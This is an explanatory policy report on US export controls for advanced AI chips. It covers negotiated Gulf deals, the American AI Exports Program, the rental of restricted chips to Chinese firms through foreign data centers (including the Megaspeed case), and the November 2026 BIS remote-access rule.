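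The department described the security requirements as rigorous and similar to those in its earlier Gulf deals. They cover physical access, network access and checks on customers' identities, and BIS will monitor compliance. The department's announcement did not include the detailed conditions. The department also linked the deal to Qatar's May 2025 promise of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes investment in the United States. That figure covers far more than chips, so it gives little idea of what Qatar paid for access to them.

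### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf agreements took a lot of senior officials' time. IFP, a Washington think tank, writes that the government spent a year on intensive high-level talks with the Emirates before President Trump's visit in May 2025, and argues that it cannot do the same for dozens of countries at once. The American AI Exports Program was meant to reach more countries by promoting standard packages of American technology.

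President Trump created the program by executive order in July 2025. Each package had to come from a group of companies, called a consortium, and cover what the order called the "full stack." A notice in the Federal Register listed its layers:

- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labeling data
- AI models
- security measures
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

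The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the program, offered selected companies priority help from American diplomats and officials in its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). These companies may also get faster export license reviews and referrals for government financing. For example, a hospital group in Brazil could buy a complete system from one consortium, and American officials would help arrange the sale. The program does not exempt anyone from export controls.

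The Commerce Department was supposed to invite proposals for the program by October 2025 but did not do so until April 2026. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that consortia submitted 78 applications by the end of June. That was three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned that the Commerce and State Departments did not have enough staff for the work.

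On November 16, 2026, the department selected 33 consortia and renamed the program the American SI Exports Program. Several companies lead more than one consortium, so IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM. According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), the software company Salesforce leads another consortium, whose package combines Salesforce's cloud system and AI models with other companies' models.

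Selection does not bring a contract or a customer, so it is too early to tell whether the program increases exports. On November 30, the department also opened a second route for companies already pursuing a specific foreign deal, which need to offer only the layers the buyer wants. This partly answers an objection from IFP, which thought the consortium requirement would complicate sales that large companies could make alone.

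These companies may not need help. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government might approve deals that companies would have made anyway. IFP's figures support this concern. American companies accounted for more than half of the money invested in AI data centers outside the United States in 2025. The two main government lenders had about $305 billion to spend over six years on projects of every kind, while IFP expected the American hyperscalers to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

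IFP therefore recommended focusing the financing on countries such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, where American and Chinese companies compete for influence and a small loan or guarantee might decide who wins. It also advised sizing projects to local demand, citing reports that a 1-gigawatt data center planned by Microsoft and G42 in Kenya had stalled.

### Negotiated deals compared with published rules

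Public limits, such as the AI Diffusion Rule's quarterly ceilings, make it easier for companies to plan. Negotiated deals have no such schedule, so a government seeking a deal has to find out what Washington will accept. But a published rule helps with planning only if it lasts, and BIS abandoned this one after four months. A company named in the July 2026 rule for the Emirates arguably has more certainty than a vetted company would have had under the Diffusion Rule, at least until policy changes again.

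Speed is harder to compare because BIS never used the AI Diffusion Rule's procedures. It had promised to decide complete Universal VEU applications within 30 days, while the Emirates waited 14 months after the May 2025 agreement for license-free access. But the rule might also have been slow for local companies, because any required agreement with their government would have involved many of the same negotiations.

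For security, negotiators can demand things that a general rule could not, such as G42's break with its Chinese partners, and can fit the conditions to a particular site. But outsiders cannot check conditions they have not seen. BIS published detailed requirements for VEUs. The Gulf terms may be equally strict, but the public has to take officials' word for it. Officials may also find it harder to insist on strict terms when they want the other government's investment or military help.

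Negotiated deals are more open to favoritism, and MGX is the clearest example. BIS promised in a single sentence, without giving a reason, to review license applications involving the firm favorably. MGX had earlier invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family. Issuers of such currencies usually earn interest on the dollars that buyers pay for them, so a $2 billion purchase can be valuable to the issuer. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned BIS's promise and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

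None of this proves that the investment influenced BIS. MGX is also a major investor in American AI companies, which could explain the sentence. But BIS did not set out criteria that other investment firms could meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treated MGX as it would have treated any other firm.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS could also make arbitrary choices when it sorted countries into tiers. But once it had set the tiers, the same limits applied to every company in the same position, and a company that thought BIS had treated it unfairly could cite a published standard.

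## Is renting a chip the same as exporting it?

U.S. export law has long treated renting a chip differently from exporting it. A company exports a chip when it sends the chip abroad. A customer who uses a chip over the internet never receives it, so BIS regarded remote access as a service, which the EAR mostly do not cover. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that nobody could sell them without a license. When BIS first restricted the practice in November 2026, it did so by controlling shipments of chips to the data centers that rent them out.

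### What BIS decided in 2009

BIS explained its position in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the rules apply. It received the question in October 2008, when cloud computing was a new business. Customers would send data, run programs on the provider's machines and get the results back, but the provider would not be able to see which programs they ran.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said that supplying computing capacity was outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. Sending the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions as well would be an export. Otherwise, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

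BIS also considered who was responsible for the results of the computation. The cloud company was not the exporter, because the customer got the main benefit. A customer abroad was not the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States. By this reasoning, if a Chinese company trained a model on rented American machines and downloaded it, nobody would clearly count as the exporter.

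One restriction still applied to cloud companies. Americans need a license to provide any service that they know will directly help with missiles in a country in group D:4, which includes China, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Under the EAR, they count as knowing if they are aware of a high probability that the service will help in this way, but a provider that cannot see its customers' programs will seldom be aware of that.

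The opinion also shows that BIS had regulated remote use before. An existing license exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, even over a network. BIS decided that this condition was impractical for clouds, where a customer's work moved among many machines and nobody could tell who had used which one. That reasoning fits AI training badly, because a company training a large model usually reserves a fixed block of chips for weeks, and the provider knows which chips they are.

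The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated its view five years later in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), this time about software that customers use on a server without downloading it. BIS said this is not an export of the software, even when the user is a foreign government agency that would need a license to receive a copy.

Both opinions came long before the chip controls of 2022, which gave the old position a much larger effect. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that data centers could offer remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips required a license.

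### Renting what they could not buy

Under the 2023 headquarters rule, a seller needed a license to ship 1,000 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. But a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips without a license and rent them all to the subsidiary, whose engineers could then run the same programs they would have run on purchased chips.

Some of the known rentals were small. In August 2024, Reuters reported, based on public tender documents, that at least 11 Chinese organizations, several linked to the state, had sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services. Shenzhen University, for example, spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account to use A100s and H100s. Some buyers went through Chinese intermediaries, so Amazon may not have known who the final users were.

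Companies rented chips on a larger scale in Southeast Asia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, where they planned to build a model and take it home.

That November, the newspaper described a similar arrangement in Indonesia, where the telecommunications company Indosat had bought servers containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai company. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 5,200 H100s by CSIS's conversion for B200s. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers.

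ByteDance's plans in Malaysia were far bigger. CSIS expected the company to lease 628 megawatts, enough to run around 450,000 H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. This is an upper limit, because a lease does not show which chips are in the building or who owns them. Legally, ByteDance could have filled the space with its own H100s only if the sellers had licenses, but it could have used H100s that belonged to a Malaysian landlord.

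There is no reliable public total for these rentals. They needed no license, so there are no license records, and cloud companies had no general duty to tell BIS who their customers were.

### Megaspeed

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), the company started in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. It had been part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, now owns all of Megaspeed, and both companies list the same two Singapore citizens as their only officers.

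Megaspeed's filings show that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. At the price CSIS gives, about $25,000 per H100, $3 billion would buy up to 120,000 of the chips, more than twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to Malaysia for three years. Press reports put Megaspeed's deals for Nvidia hardware at a total of about $12 billion. The 2024 accounts can't confirm that figure, since many of the deals may have come later.

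Megaspeed's accounts also suggest that others financed most of its equipment, perhaps through credit from suppliers or advance payments from customers. The company spent less than $1 million in cash on investments in 2024, while its assets grew by almost $3 billion.

U.S. authorities have looked into several suspicions about the company, and they differ in what they would mean legally.

| Suspicion | Would it have broken the chip rules before November 2026? | Publicly established by late November 2026? |
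|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed sent Nvidia chips to China | Yes, without a license | No |
| Its real parent is in China | Sales to it would have needed a license | No |
| It rented computing power to Chinese companies | Generally no, unless it knew of a prohibited use such as weapons work | No |

Public debate has often confused renting a chip with exporting it. Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to the NPR report *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). If that was all it did, it was using a gap that BIS had left open for 17 years.

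The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and local police inspected a site in Singapore that month. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police opened their own inquiry into suspected breaches of domestic law, and that inquiry was still under way in October 2026.

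Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and review its compliance with export controls. A full count would be useful evidence, because any chips that had gone to China would be missing. But Megaspeed is paying for the count, so investigators would want to check it themselves.

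Renting a chip is generally not the same as exporting it. U.S. export controls mainly cover the shipment or transfer of the chip itself, so a Chinese company can often lawfully use restricted chips remotely in a data center outside China. There are exceptions. In May 2025, the Commerce Department said a cloud provider may need a license if it knows a customer headquartered in China will use the chips to train an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

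NVIDIA reinstated Huang on November 23, less than two weeks later. Its board said it had heard from senior U.S. officials and was confident his return posed no national security risk. Independent directors are still conducting an inquiry. The company has also set up a board committee on export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

President Trump, who had called for Huang's return, said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). In its public statement on the case, the Justice Department also alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials, but neither statement clears Megaspeed.

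On the day Huang returned, BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, a blacklist of organizations that cannot receive items covered by the EAR without a license. BIS will review license applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say any had occurred. The listing is therefore a precaution, and investigators could still find that Megaspeed broke no law.

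The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, saying other departments had pushed for a listing. Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would work. BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to extend such a listing to goods made abroad, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS rejected this reading and said that other rules already covered foreign-made AI chips. Either way, the listing can only stop new deliveries, so Megaspeed keeps the chips it already has.

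### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024, the Biden administration's Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately owned them. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would not have banned any rentals. It relied on emergency powers to deal with cyberattacks, so it did not need to treat a rental as an export.

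The proposal covered American providers and the foreign companies that resold their services. It would not have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips, although such companies handled much of the large-scale rental. The department did not put the proposal into force, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions.

In May 2025, on the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned in guidance that a seller might need a license to ship advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider. This applied if the seller knew both that the provider would train a model for a company headquartered in China and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who helped with such training might need a license too.

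This guidance built on the restriction BIS had kept in 2009, so it had the same weakness. A seller in California would rarely know what a Chinese company planned to do with a model that did not yet exist. Renting chips to train an ordinary commercial chatbot remained lawful. The guidance probably made cautious companies ask more questions, but a provider willing to accept vague answers could keep renting out its chips.

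Congress considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS its powers. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, the bill would let the government extend existing controls to remote access if it determined that the use of an item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. BIS would still have to write the rules and decide which chips and customers to cover, because the bill would not ban rentals directly.

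The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to the *Congressional Record*. The bill went to the Senate the next day and had moved no further by June, according to CongressDocket. Senator David McCormick had introduced a matching Senate bill in December 2025, which wtfvote.us lists as referred to the Banking Committee.

The Nvidia scandal gave export control bills new momentum. In late November 2026, lawmakers were preparing to attach several of them, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill. Press coverage of that package did not mention the Remote Access Security Act. If the Senate does not pass that act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

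The bill could still matter after BIS's November rule because a Chinese company can also rent chips that are in Virginia and have not been exported. Congress could give BIS clear authority over that kind of access.

In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which is aimed at American cloud companies. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), the bill would require companies to find out whether certain foreign organizations are using American data centers to train AI models. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. Moolenaar said it would require companies to verify who their users were, so the bill may both require checks and allow voluntary reporting.

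The sponsors say the reporting provision is needed because current law prevents cloud companies from giving the government a customer's content or records, so a company that suspects misuse may be afraid to report it. The bill had no number when its sponsors announced it, and there were no reports of a vote on it by early December 2026.

### Control over the chip and control over the model

People who favor allowing rentals argue that a rented chip is much safer than a sold one. A chip in Shanghai is beyond the U.S. government's control, and its owner can use it for years for any purpose. A chip in a data center in Singapore or Virginia stays with a provider that can monitor how much a customer uses it and cut the customer off. The Chinese military would also have reason to avoid sending its secrets through a foreign company's machines. American companies also earn money from the rentals.

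The argument is strongest for inference, because a company that depends on rented chips to answer its users' questions has to keep renting them, and the provider can stop the service at any time. It is weaker for training, because the customer keeps the trained model after the rental ends.

The Malaysian case gives an idea of the scale. Suppose each of the 300 servers held eight H100s, a common arrangement, for a total of 2,400 chips. If they ran for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform:

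2,400 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million = about 7.4 × 10^24 operations

That is less than a tenth of the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But by that rule's formula, it is enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on about 12 trillion tokens. Renting the chips would cost around $10 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour.

The customer could easily take the finished model home. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the model is 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Downloading it at one gigabit per second would take less than half an hour. Even if the provider then closed the account, the customer could run the model in China on whatever chips were available there.

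This is the main reason for treating a large training run much like an export. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, argues that adversaries can use the cloud to reach chips they are barred from acquiring physically. That argument is right about training. However, a buyer keeps the chips for the next model, while a renter has to pay again and may be refused, so renting still gives Washington some influence over later training.

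One option is to restrict large training runs and leave inference alone, as the AI Diffusion Rule tried to do. That distinction has become harder to defend because developers now use a lot of inference in training, for example by having a model attempt problems many times and learn from its successes. Inference itself can also be dangerous. In explaining its November 2026 rule, BIS said that remote access could support cyber operations, weapons development and disinformation, and that a hacking campaign could be over before a provider noticed it.

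Cloud providers may also struggle to monitor their customers. A provider can detect a large training run from rental records but can't tell from them whether the model is commercial or military, and a customer can conceal its identity by renting through a local intermediary.

Much depends on the provider. Microsoft has large compliance teams and a lot to lose if it angers the U.S. government. A fast-growing foreign company may have neither, and its government may not help enforce U.S. controls. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although its police have cooperated in the Megaspeed case.

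The revenue argument is also weaker when the cloud provider is foreign. When a Chinese company rents from Amazon, both Amazon and Nvidia earn money. When it rents from a company like Megaspeed, Nvidia still sells the chips, but the rent goes to Singapore. Customer checks that apply only to American cloud companies could drive more Chinese customers to foreign providers, leaving the U.S. government with less visibility and American companies with less revenue. Nearly all providers, American or foreign, need Nvidia's chips, so the government can cover them by attaching conditions to chip sales.

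## What does the November 2026 remote-access rule change?

Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which set this requirement, also requires a license to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil unless the buyer is American, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

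The rule's main provision depends on where a data center's customers have their headquarters, and the data center can be in Malaysia, Ireland or anywhere else abroad. Some news reports described this provision wrongly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described it as covering data centers "in arms-embargoed nations," but chips going to data centers inside China have needed a license since 2022.

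BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, so it could still change the terms.

### How the new control works

The control is in a new section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), 744.24. It regulates the shipment of a chip to a data center, which was always an export, based on what the data center will do with the chip. It does not define renting out the chip as an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows, but does not entirely reverse, BIS's 2009 position that cloud computing falls outside the EAR.

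**Knowledge.** A seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that serves these customers, which includes being aware of a high probability that they will. BIS also expects sellers and data centers to check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. The rule covers indirect access, so a Chinese company that rents through a Singaporean reseller is covered if the seller knows about the arrangement.

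**The threshold.** The control applies when the data center provides these customers with more than 12 million TPP. For the H100, at about 15,800 TPP each, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

CSIS's conversion implies about 60,800 TPP for Nvidia's newer GB300:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,800 = about 197 GB300s

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so three racks are enough to exceed the threshold.

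This limit is low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary company in a Tier 2 country buy more than twice as much every year without being vetted. Even at their theoretical peak, 760 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which that rule would have controlled a model's weights. But a higher limit would have missed some of the rentals that worried Washington. The Chinese engineers who carried their data to a Malaysian data center in suitcases probably rented about three times the new limit there, and the servers INF Tech used in Indonesia were almost seven times the limit.

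TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use, not how long it uses them. A customer with 1,000 H100s for a weekend is over the threshold, while one with 700 for a year is under it.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the control by dividing a customer's work among its linked sites. A Chinese customer with 150 GB300s in Malaysia and 100 in Ireland would be under the threshold at each site but over it in total.

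The rule is less clear about whether several small customers count separately or together toward the threshold. Its summary refers to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, but its description of the control refers to "an entity." A cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and how customers are added together.

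The rule can apply when chips are put to a new use after purchase, such as when a data center buys them to serve local banks and rents them to a Chinese AI developer a year later. The EAR treat some changes in an item's use as a transfer within the country, and BIS relies on this to require a license before the new service begins. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, has to apply, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

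The EAR often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but BIS does not allow that exemption here. A server built in Taiwan is covered if it contains covered American chips, no matter how small a share of its value they make up.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, with no stated default. A Chinese-owned company that wants to buy the same chips faces a presumption of denial, so BIS still treats renting somewhat more leniently than owning.

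**Training and inference.** The AI Diffusion Rule restricted chip rentals only for training very large models. The new control also covers inference. BIS said it wanted to limit computing power that customers could use for "training or running" advanced models. Operators therefore don't have to determine whether a customer is training a model or running one.

Cloud providers do have to identify commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS exempted these systems because it considers them less of a threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which runs TikTok's recommendations and also trains AI models. The same chip can do both jobs at different times, and a cloud provider may not be able to tell from rental records which one it is doing. The exemption spares ordinary businesses, but it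 also gives an obvious excuse to a customer that wants to hide a training run.

**Existing services.** Data centers that already provided this much computing power to these customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. The deadline falls less than a month after comments close. Data centers that miss it will "face future export restrictions." The wording suggests that BIS is relying mainly on operators' need for new chips, since chips that have already arrived are harder to control.

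The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, and BIS cannot cover them unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. Until then, the rule could lead some Chinese customers to use American data centers, where the government can at least investigate more easily.

### Licenses for five more countries

BIS now requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. It says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

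The rule exempts companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States from the license requirement if the seller meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia without applying for a license, while a Malaysian or British company that wants the same chips has to apply.

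The exclusion is much simpler than Universal VEU status, the AI Diffusion Rule's approval for companies that wanted to build in many countries. A Universal VEU had to pass a government review, meet detailed security standards and keep most of its computing power in the United States and its closest partners. Under the new rule, an American company can put any amount of its computing power in Malaysia without approval. Oracle gains the most, because its Malaysian plans would probably have exceeded the old 7 percent limit.

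By the same comparison, companies from close allies are worse off. A British or Japanese cloud company could have applied for Universal VEU status just as an American one could, but its nationality now puts it at a disadvantage in these five countries.

The exclusion also protects chips less well than the old standards would have. It gives BIS frequent information about where American companies send their chips, but it does not require guards, staff vetting or annual audits. BIS is relying on American companies to protect their own equipment, which they have good commercial reasons to do, but American ownership does not make a thief inside a Malaysian data center less dangerous.

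### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the EAR, as the table shows.

| Provision | Status since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| License requirement for every country | Repealed |
| Control on model weights (4E091) | Repealed |
| Several of the 2025 license exceptions | Repealed |
| License exception for hardware manufacturers (ACM) | Kept |
| Worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | Kept |
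| License requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Restored |

The worldwide foreign direct product rule makes the new control far more effective because it covers chips that are shipped directly from Taiwan to a data center in Ireland or India. BIS therefore kept a part of the Biden administration's rule that serves a goal both administrations share.

Repealing the control on weights removes a license requirement that BIS had never enforced. It also means BIS now tries to stop a Chinese company from training a model abroad but has no equivalent control on the finished model. A Chinese company that trains a model abroad on chips below the threshold can take the weights home.

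The changes for manufacturers build on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under that rule, foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a designer to order AI chips while claiming they are for something else. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome the presumption when the designer or its parent company is located in a place where exports need a license. Designers can avoid the presumption by becoming "approved," and an April 2026 rule (BIS, 2026) gave them until December 31 to apply.

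### Three data center operators

Suppose an American hyperscaler wants to install 20,000 GB300s in the Malaysian state of Johor. It needs no license for Malaysia as long as the seller files the reports. If the hyperscaler ships the chips itself, it is the exporter and files them.

A Shanghai start-up then asks to rent 500 of the GB300 chips, or about 30 million TPP. The exclusion for American companies applies only to the five-country requirement, so the hyperscaler needs a license under section 744.24 before it starts the service. It could avoid this requirement by renting the start-up fewer than 197 GB300s, but it would have to count any the start-up already uses at linked sites. Hyperscalers routinely connect their data centers, so it might have to check the start-up's use in every country. The hyperscaler could also serve the start-up from Virginia, where the new control does not apply.

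A Singapore company owns 2,000 H100s and has rented 1,000 of them to the subsidiary of a Beijing AI developer since 2025. The rented chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 15.8 million. The company has until February 17 to get a license, or it could cut the rental to 750 chips to stay below the threshold.

The company also needs a license to buy more chips for any customer, because it is in Singapore and has no American parent. If it keeps serving the Beijing developer above the threshold, both the import and remote-access license requirements will apply to the new chips. If the tenant instead uses the chips only to recommend products in a shopping app, the company can continue that service without a license under section 744.24, but it still needs one to import more chips.

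A French cloud company has linked data centers in France and Thailand. Its customers include hospitals, banks, a Chinese game developer that uses 500 H100s and a Swedish carmaker that uses 300. The carmaker counts as a restricted customer because it has a Chinese parent, as Volvo Cars does. The game developer and the carmaker together use about 12.6 million TPP, which is over the threshold if the cloud company has to add their use together.

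The rule could also affect the French company's other customers. The control covers chips bound for a data center that provides this much computing power to restricted customers, and BIS's description does not limit it to the chips those customers use. New chips for the French hospitals might therefore need a license too. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power for restricted customers from the rest. The French company could move the carmaker and the game developer to a site with no link to its other sites, though it would lose some efficiency.

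It will also need a license for every chip it sends to Thailand, while an American competitor in the same city will not. The rule could burden such a company more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have in France, where buyers would mostly have needed only to sign a certificate.

### Reactions in Washington

In its press release, BIS took the unusual step of crediting the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with directing the work on the rule and drafting its text. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

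Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later publicly criticized the Commerce Department over Megaspeed, so the wording may reflect the same dispute. BIS's own specialists may not have chosen the wording, which could also affect how the rule works. BIS has to interpret the rule, answer exporters' questions and decide on licenses with other departments.

Members of Congress who favored tighter controls welcomed the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called it an important step and said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years." His Cloud Security Act addresses the use of data centers in the United States, which the rule does not cover.

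### Reactions in Malaysia

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. The government told operators to comply. It planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

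Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the licensing process and the rules on providing data center services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Third-party services are central to the rule. A Malaysian data center owner needs to know whether it is responsible only for its own tenants or also for the customers to whom those tenants rent computing power. BIS's reference to "indirect" access suggests that the owner has to consider both. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that Malaysian companies needed clearer guidance and support.

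Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia had concerns about the restrictions but needed American investment. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He rejected the same condition for companies from China or elsewhere, saying they must be free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets.

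Anwar's remarks were mostly about chips made in Malaysia, whereas the new license requirement concerns chips going into Malaysian data centers, so the two governments' positions may conflict less than they seem to. The rule does not prohibit a Chinese company from building a data center in Malaysia with Chinese chips. But Anwar's statement suggests he would resist if Washington later demanded that Malaysia turn away all Chinese tenants.

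The exclusion for American companies lets Google continue its $15 billion project in Malaysia without applying for licenses, which may make the rule easier for the Malaysian government to accept. Local developers now have a stronger reason to lease their buildings to American companies, because an American tenant can bring in chips much more easily than a Malaysian or Chinese one.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

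BIS also made assertions in the rule about the legal status of data centers that had already provided remote access to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable." If some of the earlier rentals already needed a license, the companies involved could face penalties for them. Otherwise, operators only have to follow the new requirements from November 2026.

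BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 give operators a strong defense, as does its May 2025 warning, which covered only weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A company that rented chips for an ordinary chatbot would have had little reason to think it needed permission.

The defense is weaker if a Chinese-owned company received the chips, even in a data center outside China. The headquarters rule had covered such deliveries since 2023, despite later confusion over whether BIS was enforcing it. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had reached these companies in that time. BIS has let operators keep using those chips for now, and an operator could have them in the same building as its own rental chips, where different rules would apply to each.

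### Can BIS enforce it?

Private companies hold much of the information needed to enforce the rule. On December 1, Johari said Malaysian authorities were struggling because they lacked proper records of who had bought chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He had asked the United States for the importers' names. AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) adds that Malaysia wants the list to help stop companies from moving the chips to other countries.

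Washington may find it hard to provide a full list. Most Malaysian buyers needed no license before November 2026, so BIS has no license records for those sales. It could ask Nvidia, but Nvidia may know only the first buyer. U.S. law also generally keeps license applications confidential, which could complicate sharing newer records.

BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status under the export controls. It could also blacklist companies or temporarily ban exports to them. These threats may persuade a government that has been ignoring evasion to act, but they are less useful against one that wants to cooperate and can't tell where the chips are.

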